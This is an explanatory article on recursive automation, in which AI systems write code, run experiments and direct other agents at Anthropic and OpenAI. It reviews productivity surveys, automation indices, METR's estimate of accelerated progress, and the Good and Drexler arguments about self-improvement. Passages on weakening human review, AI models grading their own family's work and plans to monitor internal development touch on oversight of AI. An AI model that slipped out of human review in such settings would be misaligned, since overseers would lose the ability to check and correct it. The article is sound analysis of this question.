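# Recursive automation: AI systems that build and supervise other AI systems, and what this does to human influence

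## How AI development moved from people using AI to AI directing AI

Recursive automation is the use of AI systems to build and supervise other AI systems. Developing a large AI model involves writing the training software, choosing and running experiments, diagnosing failed training runs, testing the finished model and deciding whether to release it. For most of the field's history, people did all of this work. Since about 2023, the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given a growing share of it to their own models, some of which now start and direct other models. This shift matters for how fast AI improves and for human influence over outcomes, because part of that influence came from the fact that no step happened unless a person did it.

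### From snippets to delegation

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the company's history into stages. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, like the staff of any other technology firm. Chatbots then let a programmer describe a function, get back a few lines of code and paste them into a text editor. The chatbot had no direct access to the software, so a person still had to make every change.

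Coding agents removed that step in 2025. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again, while the person gives instructions instead of typing the code. In a separate analysis of coding sessions, Anthropic tried to measure this division of labour by using a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change or which commands to run. These counts are a rough guide to control, because one decision about the goal can matter more than many decisions about commands.

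By mid-2026 Anthropic's agents could hand hours of work to other agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same arrangement among its researchers and distinguishes the agents that a person launches from the "subagents" that those agents create. The person who starts such a chain may see only the final result, and an AI system will have written the instructions for most of the work. That person's role is closer to managing than to using AI, with no direct contact with most of the agents involved.

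In the last stage, which is still hypothetical, agents would build and train new models themselves, and each model would produce the next. Anthropic dates this stage "20XX" with a question mark. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found no measured area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Opinions vary widely on how far away this stage is. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Clark's test is whether a system could "plausibly" build its own successor, which is easier to meet than a company actually letting one do so. His estimate is one well-placed person's judgement of the public evidence, and he offers no forecasting model that others could check.

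*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that there may be no recognisable day on which AI starts directing the development of AI, and that the change will happen almost entirely out of public view. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raises the same concern about visibility. It says that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

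The figures that companies do release suggest that the practice is widespread. Google reported in October 2024 that AI wrote 25% of its new code, and in April 2026 it reported 75%. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic. The companies count differently, so the gap between their latest figures means little. The upward trend is harder to dismiss, and it extends to Google, whose codebase is far older and larger than that of either of the two start-ups.

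### The parts of AI research

The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much of AI research is automated. Measuring that requires a list of what researchers do, and nobody had published a good one until 2026. O\*NET, the standard database of work tasks in the United States, covers about 1,000 occupations, including computer research scientists. But the first task it lists for them, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, could describe almost any computing job.

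Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, gives a finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which splits the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks across six phases. The table follows an imaginary project through these phases. In this project, a team wants to know whether a new recipe for post-training (the training a model receives after its first long pass over text) improves a model's mathematics.

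| Phase | What belongs to it | A task in this project |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choose whether the recipe deserves a larger run |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Specify the comparison and the result that would count as success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the experiment code |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Watch the run, catch a fault as it emerges and restore the run |
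| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out why the new model did badly on one set of problems |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Write a memo with the main results |

Google's 75% falls almost entirely in the third row. A company could hand over all of Build and most of Run to AI while its staff still made every choice in the first row. Its research would probably count as "mostly automated" if measured by hours of labour, but not if measured by the choices that determine the company's direction.

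Epoch AI also gives each task a score from 0 to 5. At 2, the AI speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that its scores are subjective. It also raises a more serious problem, which is that the list describes how people do research, and AI systems might do it differently. If agents can pass results to each other directly, nobody needs the memo in the last row, and a drop in the number of human tasks would then reflect a change in the work as much as any gain in AI ability. For now, agents work inside research processes that people designed, so the list fits reasonably well.

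### Good's argument and Drexler's alternative

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than the practice. The British mathematician Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), an essay that later authors usually date to 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive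 self-improvement".

The first steps are hard to fault, given the premise, but "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine's ability to design a better successor doesn't determine how much better the successor will be or how long it will take to make. If every improvement uses up the easy ideas and leaves harder ones, each generation of machines could design a better one forever, but at a slowing rate.

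Good also wrote as though one machine would do the whole job, and many later discussions kept that picture of a single mind rewriting itself. The engineer K. Eric Drexler rejected it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which treats research and development as an ordinary process made up of tasks that people can inspect and automate piece by piece. If AI advances can speed up all human tasks, they can also speed up the AI research tasks that people still do. This does not require a machine that changes itself. One system searches for better network designs, another tests the results, others monitor deployed products or interpret what users ask for, and the improvement comes from all of them together. Drexler calls these functions services. On his account, agents are one kind of product that the services can make, but the services do not need an agent to run them.

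From this, Drexler drew the comforting conclusion that stable systems would build other stable systems, developers could test each product before release, and people could guide applications closely while basic research moved ahead with little guidance. He also thought fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time.

Drexler's account has partly held up. Companies are automating AI research task by task, and no self-rewriting AI has appeared. But Drexler expected that specialised tools could do this work without general agents, and the companies have used general models instead. At Anthropic, the same Claude models write code, review it and run experiments. These models are harder to confine to one task than a translation service is, so his case for safety applies to them only in part.

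### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Good's short passage combines several claims that can be true or false independently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates most of them.

AI R&D automation is the transfer of AI research and development tasks from people to AI systems, in part or in full. It is clearly under way. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish it from automatability, the point at which AI could make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might have such a system and still keep its researchers, because regulation requires it or because organisations change slowly.

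Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems develop their own successors. In its broadest sense, the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which Cunningham and colleagues point out would include almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. Anthropic uses it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor autonomously. The narrow sense is more useful because the broad one adds nothing to the word "automation".

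Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. Those inputs need not disappear. A laboratory with a fixed staff of a thousand people, all still choosing experiments, could in principle show self-sustaining acceleration if better models made them productive enough. Conversely, a laboratory with no human researchers might slow down year after year because new ideas had become so hard to find. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration, though people who debate recursive self-improvement in public often assume it is both.

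In the strict sense that Cunningham and colleagues adopt, an intelligence explosion occurs when AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Equations can behave this way but real quantities don't, so the definition is useful mainly as the extreme case. Acceleration can also last for a while before a shortage of chips, data or another input limits it. Most writers use the term more loosely, in a sense closer to Good's, to mean a short period in which machine abilities far surpass human ones. Even in this looser sense, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, a report by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats automation and an explosion as separate steps. It first supposes that AI systems have taken over AI research, and only then examines whether better software alone, without more chip factories, would produce runaway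 progress.

### Why the slowest part matters so much

Arguments about acceleration depend on how strongly an output responds to its inputs. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory's research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to the number of its researchers, one percent more researchers yields about half a percent more output. If the elasticity stays at 0.5, output grows with the square root of the headcount, so the laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its output. Self-sustaining acceleration needs a strong response around the whole loop, from better AI to faster research and back to better AI.

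One reason for the response to weaken is a bottleneck, the step that limits the whole when everything else speeds up. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl's name has followed since the 1960s, gives the arithmetic. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI speeds up 80% of a 40-hour research job by a factor of 50, those 32 hours shrink to about 38 minutes. The other eight hours don't change, so the whole job takes 8.64 hours, which is about 4.6 times faster. Even if the AI part took no time, the job would still take eight hours, so the speed-up can never exceed a factor of five.

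Making the AI even faster now does little to speed up the whole job. One percent more speed in the automated part makes the job only about 0.07% faster, compared with 0.8% at the start. The human part, once a fifth of the time, is now 93% of it. Anthropic reports that code review by its engineers became a bottleneck once agents produced much more code. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort.

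This could be seen as good news for the researchers, and the same calculation shows how much a company gains by removing them from the remaining steps. If the automated share rises from 80% to 95% and automated steps still run 50 times faster, the overall speed-up rises from 4.6 to about 14.5 times.

The law has limits as a model of research. It applies to a fixed job, but the job changes when experiments become easy to run. A team that can run a hundred of them may need less skill in guessing which one will work. People also do some of the remaining work while the agents do theirs. Still, even if AI does a large percentage of a laboratory's work, the effect on the laboratory's pace can vary widely depending on what work remains.

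### Where human influence comes from

People have power over outcomes when others need their work. A researcher whose judgement a laboratory cannot replace can bargain, object or leave, and the project suffers for it. Going by Amdahl's law, this power may grow during partial automation, at least for the few people who do the steps that still limit the project's speed, and then collapse when an AI system can do those steps too. The same applies outside laboratories to anyone whose income depends on an employer's need for labour.

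Another source of human influence is the ability to make decisions and enforce them. OpenAI says that people there still choose what the research is for, which findings deserve a follow-up, and whether to enlarge, halt or release a system. People can keep this authority even when machines are faster and cheaper, but they must understand what they are deciding, have time to consider it, and be able to make a refusal hold. An engineer who approves changes too quickly to understand them still has the formal right to decide but exercises little real control.

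Ownership and votes give people influence that does not depend on their labour. A shareholder can receive income from a company and have a say in it without working there, and a citizen can vote for a government that taxes or restricts it. These powers could last even if human labour were no longer needed, provided that courts and governments kept honouring them. Votes, at one per person, are spread more evenly than shares in AI companies. Most people have never worked in an AI laboratory and cannot stop a training run, so voting may be their most direct influence over recursive automation.

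## Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code

Anthropic has measured its reliance on Claude in several parts of its work, from writing code to choosing what to try next in an investigation. It published most of these measurements in *When AI builds itself*. They get harder to trust as they get closer to research, because judging whether a researcher made a good choice is more subjective than counting lines of code, and Anthropic used Claude as the judge. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speedup comes from AI.

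### Lines of code

Of the lines Anthropic merged into its production code in May 2026, it could trace more than 80% to Claude. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company calls its 80% figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and because automatic generators, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. That seems fair, but the share is a poor guide to who made the decisions, because a line counts as Claude's whether the engineer gave a one-sentence goal or a page of exact instructions.

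The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when agents began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality.

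How much the eightfold figure overstates the gain depends on the rest of an engineer's job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion and not METR's, considers the case in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of non-coding work. By Amdahl's law, output could then rise eightfold only if that work had taken an eighth of the day or less before AI, which is hard to believe.

So something else must have changed as well. Claude may also speed up planning and checking, or engineers may now merge code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic gives an example of such extra work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes are useful, but the company would probably never have spent four years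 of an engineer's time on them, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of labour saved.

### What staff think they gain

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Limiting the question to those projects usefully excludes work that people took on only because Claude made it easy. Even so, respondents had to guess how productive they would be without AI, and some hardly remember working that way. One employee told colleagues they had last written code about five months earlier. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, and it cites METR research in which developers could overestimate their own gains from AI.

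METR (2026) had already criticised how Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used an earlier staff survey. It concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the 4x figure. It gives a low-confidence guess that AI was speeding up the staff's labour by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also predicts that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the matter would put the number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

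By October, employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The numbers came from informal Slack polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated them as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. The rise between polls may deserve more attention than the level, since people who overrated themselves in July probably did so in October too, but it still can't support a precise figure.

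### Success rates and speed tests

Anthropic also uses a Claude model to assess records of coding sessions, so this measure does not depend on staff's reports about themselves. The model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days Anthropic would normally expect.

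The judge and the worker belong to the same family of models, so they may miss the same bugs. The measure of success also depends on how often engineers correct Claude, and they make fewer corrections both when its work is better and when they check it less closely. If they came to trust Claude during those six months and stopped checking some of its results, the success rate would rise even if the work stayed the same. That could explain some of the 50 points, but hardly all of them. Anthropic itself warns that changes in the workload can move the rate in the short term.

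The training-code task doesn't need a judge of this sort. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

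This is the most solid of the June measurements because it is scored by timing the code, but it is also the narrowest. The size of the speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training, where engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy waste. The company thinks the useful comparisons are between models, and between the models and a person, on identical code. However, the human figure covers less than a day's work, and Anthropic gives none for a person who works for a month. Claude is plainly very good at this kind of problem, in which someone else has set the goal and an automatic test immediately shows whether an attempt worked, but much of research has neither a preset goal nor such a test.

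### The next-step test

Anthropic tried to measure research judgement, often called taste, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, Anthropic found a moment where the researcher took a detour before the work returned to a productive direction. It then showed various Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

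On 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With so few moments, each figure has a margin of sampling error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic says the test behind the 64% figure is not a like-for-like comparison. The company deliberately picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, so the result does not prove that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

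A rough calculation gives an idea of how much the choice of moments matters. Suppose that every decision a researcher makes is either a detour or a strong move, and that the model wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% of the time on strong moves. For the model to win half of all comparisons, about 68% of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours:

0.68 × 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.20 ≈ 0.50.

A researcher who got two out of three decisions wrong would not keep their job at Anthropic for long. The calculation is crude, because many real decisions fall between the two groups and the 20% figure is for several models rather than the best one. Still, the researchers were probably well ahead of the models on ordinary decisions.

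The judge's hindsight makes the results harder to interpret. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge knew where the researcher's path had led but had to estimate where the alternative would have gone. Alternatives look better after a path has failed and less necessary after it has worked, so hindsight probably raised the 64% and lowered the 20%. It is a weaker objection to the trend, since newer models did better on the same moments. The test gives some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving on short-range decisions within an investigation that a person has already chosen, but it doesn't measure how well Claude chooses what to investigate. When Claude agents designed every experiment in an AI safety project in April 2026, people still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

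### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much of the company's overall AI research and development AI performs, using Epoch AI's levels from 0 to 5. The resulting R&D Automation Index draws on internal work records, including Slack messages. At level 3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", AI works under close human direction. At level 4, which it calls "leads", a person gives a high-level prompt and supervises, Mint reports. The word "leads" is generous, because a leader usually decides where to go, and at level 4 a person has already decided that and the AI does most of the work.

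Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or level 4 (Claude leads), so roughly two-thirds was at level 3. None of it had reached level 5, full autonomy.

Because the scale has steps, a gradual improvement in ability could have produced the rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If a large amount of work sat just below the line between "close direction" and "high-level prompt", a modest improvement would move much of it across at once. Staff could also have moved some of it by writing shorter prompts. The rise is still real, since people who supervise instead of directing have handed over some of the direction. But the index could rise more slowly, or jump again, without a matching change in what Claude can do.

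Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This matters more here than in a timed test, because the rater has to infer from chat messages and documents how closely a person directed a task. Much of that direction may never be written down. If a researcher rejects three plans in person, for example, Slack has no record of it, and Claude would get credit for the fourth. A change of rater between February and August would also have affected the comparison, because a newer model may read the same records differently. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such metrics from inside. If they rated a sample of the same tasks by hand, the public would know how far to trust the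 26% figure.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of this trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and full automation is plausibly near by the end of that year. Six months of data is a thin basis for this extrapolation, which also assumes that the trend will continue past level 4 to a level that no part of the measured work had reached.

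### Is progress itself any faster?

A company could automate most of its tasks and still improve its models at the old pace. Anthropic has therefore set a threshold in its safety policy for the pace itself, at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By the time it gets there, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

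In its risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold. Its estimates of the speed-up then rose gradually in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, by thezvi's account, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Both figures are close to a doubling but still below it.

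METR's estimate followed on 5 November. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen key staff. They relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. According to the findings thezvi quotes, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3. Their estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because they included newer, unreleased models.

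METR looked for causes of the faster pace other than AI. It was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess was that AI use accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is short of a doubling, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

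METR names several other weak points in the estimate. The score covers easily verified tasks, on which AI companies may be improving faster than on messier work. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. The largest obstacle for an outside reader is secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions, but said it is "hard to say exactly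 how much" AI speeds up the research.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but contradicted Anthropic in finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR also said the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

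On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, it told investors in a filing for its stock market listing that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the filing is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, while the card covers only one existing model. The doubling is therefore a forecast that Anthropic is prepared to act on, but the company has not shown that its current models have caused one.

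A doubling is also far less than the 4 or 12 times that employees report for themselves. Some of the difference is surely exaggeration. The rest is to be expected from Amdahl's law when a few steps still run at human speed.

### What the staff do now

*The AI Builder Brief* (2026), from the IT services company Cognizant, summarises Anthropic's October 2026 data on its own workforce, which give some idea of how jobs have changed around those steps. By August, agents under employees' direction logged six hours for every human hour. That ratio measures activity rather than output, since one person can start several agents at once and throw away most of what they produce. Writing instructions for agents, reviewing their output and monitoring automated pipelines grew from 10% to 22% of employee sessions. Nearly four-fifths of sessions still went to other work, so it would be premature to describe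 Anthropic's engineers as full-time managers of agents.

Hiring has changed more sharply. Junior roles fell from 27% of technical hires to 9%, and hiring managers began to put autonomy and judgement ahead of technical expertise and the ability to implement ideas. The junior share could have fallen because Anthropic hired fewer juniors or because it hired many more senior people. Anthropic describes a normal career there as moving from fixing a broken button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what the team should build next. Claude now does much of the early-stage work. If people acquire judgement by working through these stages, the company may save on junior staff today and later run short of people who can tell whether Claude is right.

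Humans still choose the goals. Employees have more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue, so someone has to drop most of them, and Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals are worth choosing. Staff also decide which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. METR heard from Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far, although it saw signs that these would soon play a larger role.

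Code review is the task under the most pressure. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as in 2024 has eight times as much to review, but can't read eight times faster. Human review became a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, which would leave them only the reviewing. A reviewer who falls behind can hold up the agents or read less carefully. Reading less carefully has no immediate consequences, but the reviewer's understanding of the code can fade. One employee described days on which everything breaks for no clear reason, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

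## OpenAI, where agents log more hours than researchers

OpenAI published accounts of its own automation on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Its main measure is how often an agent finishes a task alone, whereas Anthropic's index measures how closely a person directs the work. OpenAI's measure makes it easier to see where agents fail. Over the year, OpenAI's agents ran for many more hours and finished more of the tasks researchers gave them, but there is little evidence that its models improve much faster as a result.

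### An intern now, a researcher by 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and in its first report it announced that it had one. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, and the quoted phrase leaves room for a person to step in partway through a task. In the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The claim is probably true but modest, because a system can meet this definition and still often need help.

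The next goal, an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is much harder. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions, though OpenAI still wants humans to supervise it. The intern starts after a person has handled Decide, the first of Epoch AI's six phases, while the researcher would take over part of that phase too. OpenAI saw little of this by August. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) its agents produced. But that share would be small even if agents planned a great deal, because cancelling an experiment takes a sentence and coding one can take thousands of lines.

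### Hours and dollars

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

The November figure is 5.7, which looks like a rise of about 80%, but the denominator is different. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) gives it per researcher per calendar day, weekends included. If researchers work five eight-hour days a week, the figure that compares with August's is

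5.7 × 7/5 ≈ 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday,

or about 2.6 times the August level. The same conversion fits what OpenAI said about the spring. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives a starting point of 0.5 per researcher per day, which Infobae's elevenfold rise places in May. That comes to 0.7 per human workday, so people were still ahead.

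Like Anthropic's count of agent hours, this measures activity, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the August figure includes subagents and agents that run side by side. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once at their daily peak, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen.

The growth looks even steeper in dollars. OpenAI values its staff's use of agents at what an outside customer would pay. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the median researcher's use at $14 a day in late March, and Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* gives $162 for July. By mid-August it was more than $600. OpenAI reports that the median reached $2,400 in October, up 62% in a month, and that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

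The September chart climbed most steeply in late July, and the programmer Simon Willison wondered why. A change of model can cause such a jump. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship in September, launched at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's smaller Sol model costs a fifth of that, so a researcher who moved the same work from Sol to Astra would seem to use five times as much. Price cuts can also hide growth. OpenAI cut the main token prices by 20% with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the second report, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, so the same work will cost less on paper from then on. Hours are a crude measure of how much work agents do, but a better one than cost.

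OpenAI says the gap between its heaviest users and the rest is growing, but it hasn't grown steadily. Usage at the 90th percentile was close to twelve times the median in August, about seven times in September and nearly ten times in October. In each of these months, a small part of the staff probably directed most of the agents' work.

### What the success rates count

OpenAI runs an AI classifier over the records of agent sessions to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and to mark it as a success or a failure based on evidence of the outcome. In the September analysis, OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and monthly points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. In November, it estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks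 from 13% to 35%. The September rates also counted successes in which a person had helped, so the two reports should not be combined into one series.

The averages combine results that vary widely by type of work. OpenAI reports the rates for monitoring runs, launching runs and writing inference code, and iXBT reports the other two.

| Kind of work | Tasks that agents finished alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
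| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference means running a finished model, and serving means delivering its answers to users. Code for both has to fit into a large existing system and stay fast under heavy load, and an agent can easily write code that runs but isn't good enough. Monitoring is easier because a crash or a sudden jump in the error is hard to miss. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* shows a similar pattern in broader categories for August to October. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure.

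Agents can still be useful for inference code at a rate of 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, helped improve OpenAI's serving software and cut the total cost of serving by 20%, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. An engineer can throw away three attempts if the fourth saves a fifth of the bill, as long as there is a test to identify the good one. But someone has to set up that test and decide whether to trust it.

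How far the doubling reflects better agents is uncertain, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose that they gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and inference code, and that the agents never improved. If monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks, the overall success rate would be about 30%:

0.1 × 79% + 0.9 × 25% ≈ 30%.

If it grew to four-tenths, the rate would be about 47%. A shift of this kind did happen. OpenAI found that technical help and monitoring, the kinds of work agents do best, were among the uses that grew most notably between January and August. But it measured this growth in tokens, not in the number of tasks of a given length, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the shift contributed.

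Delegation can also push the rate down, because a researcher who trusts an agent more will give it harder problems, and it will fail at some of them. OpenAI says its staff now delegate longer and higher-level tasks more often. It acknowledges that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the improvement, but doesn't say how much. The safest conclusion is that agents got better at some long tasks by an unknown amount.

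The classifier has to determine how a task ended, which is easier for a crashed training run than for an open question about why a model reasons badly. The tasks it excludes as uncertain are therefore probably closer to research than the ones it keeps. TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If the classifier misses such a mistake, it will record the task as a success.

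### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where the key ideas in its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pre-training researchers, who work on a model's first long pass over text, credited people with every idea they named as central. Models had helped implement those ideas. At the launch, OpenAI had said that earlier models played a substantial part in training GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with the interviews if that part was mostly implementation.

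The answers for GPT-6.2 Astra differed in pre-training, where researchers described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. Another said the main idea was their own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

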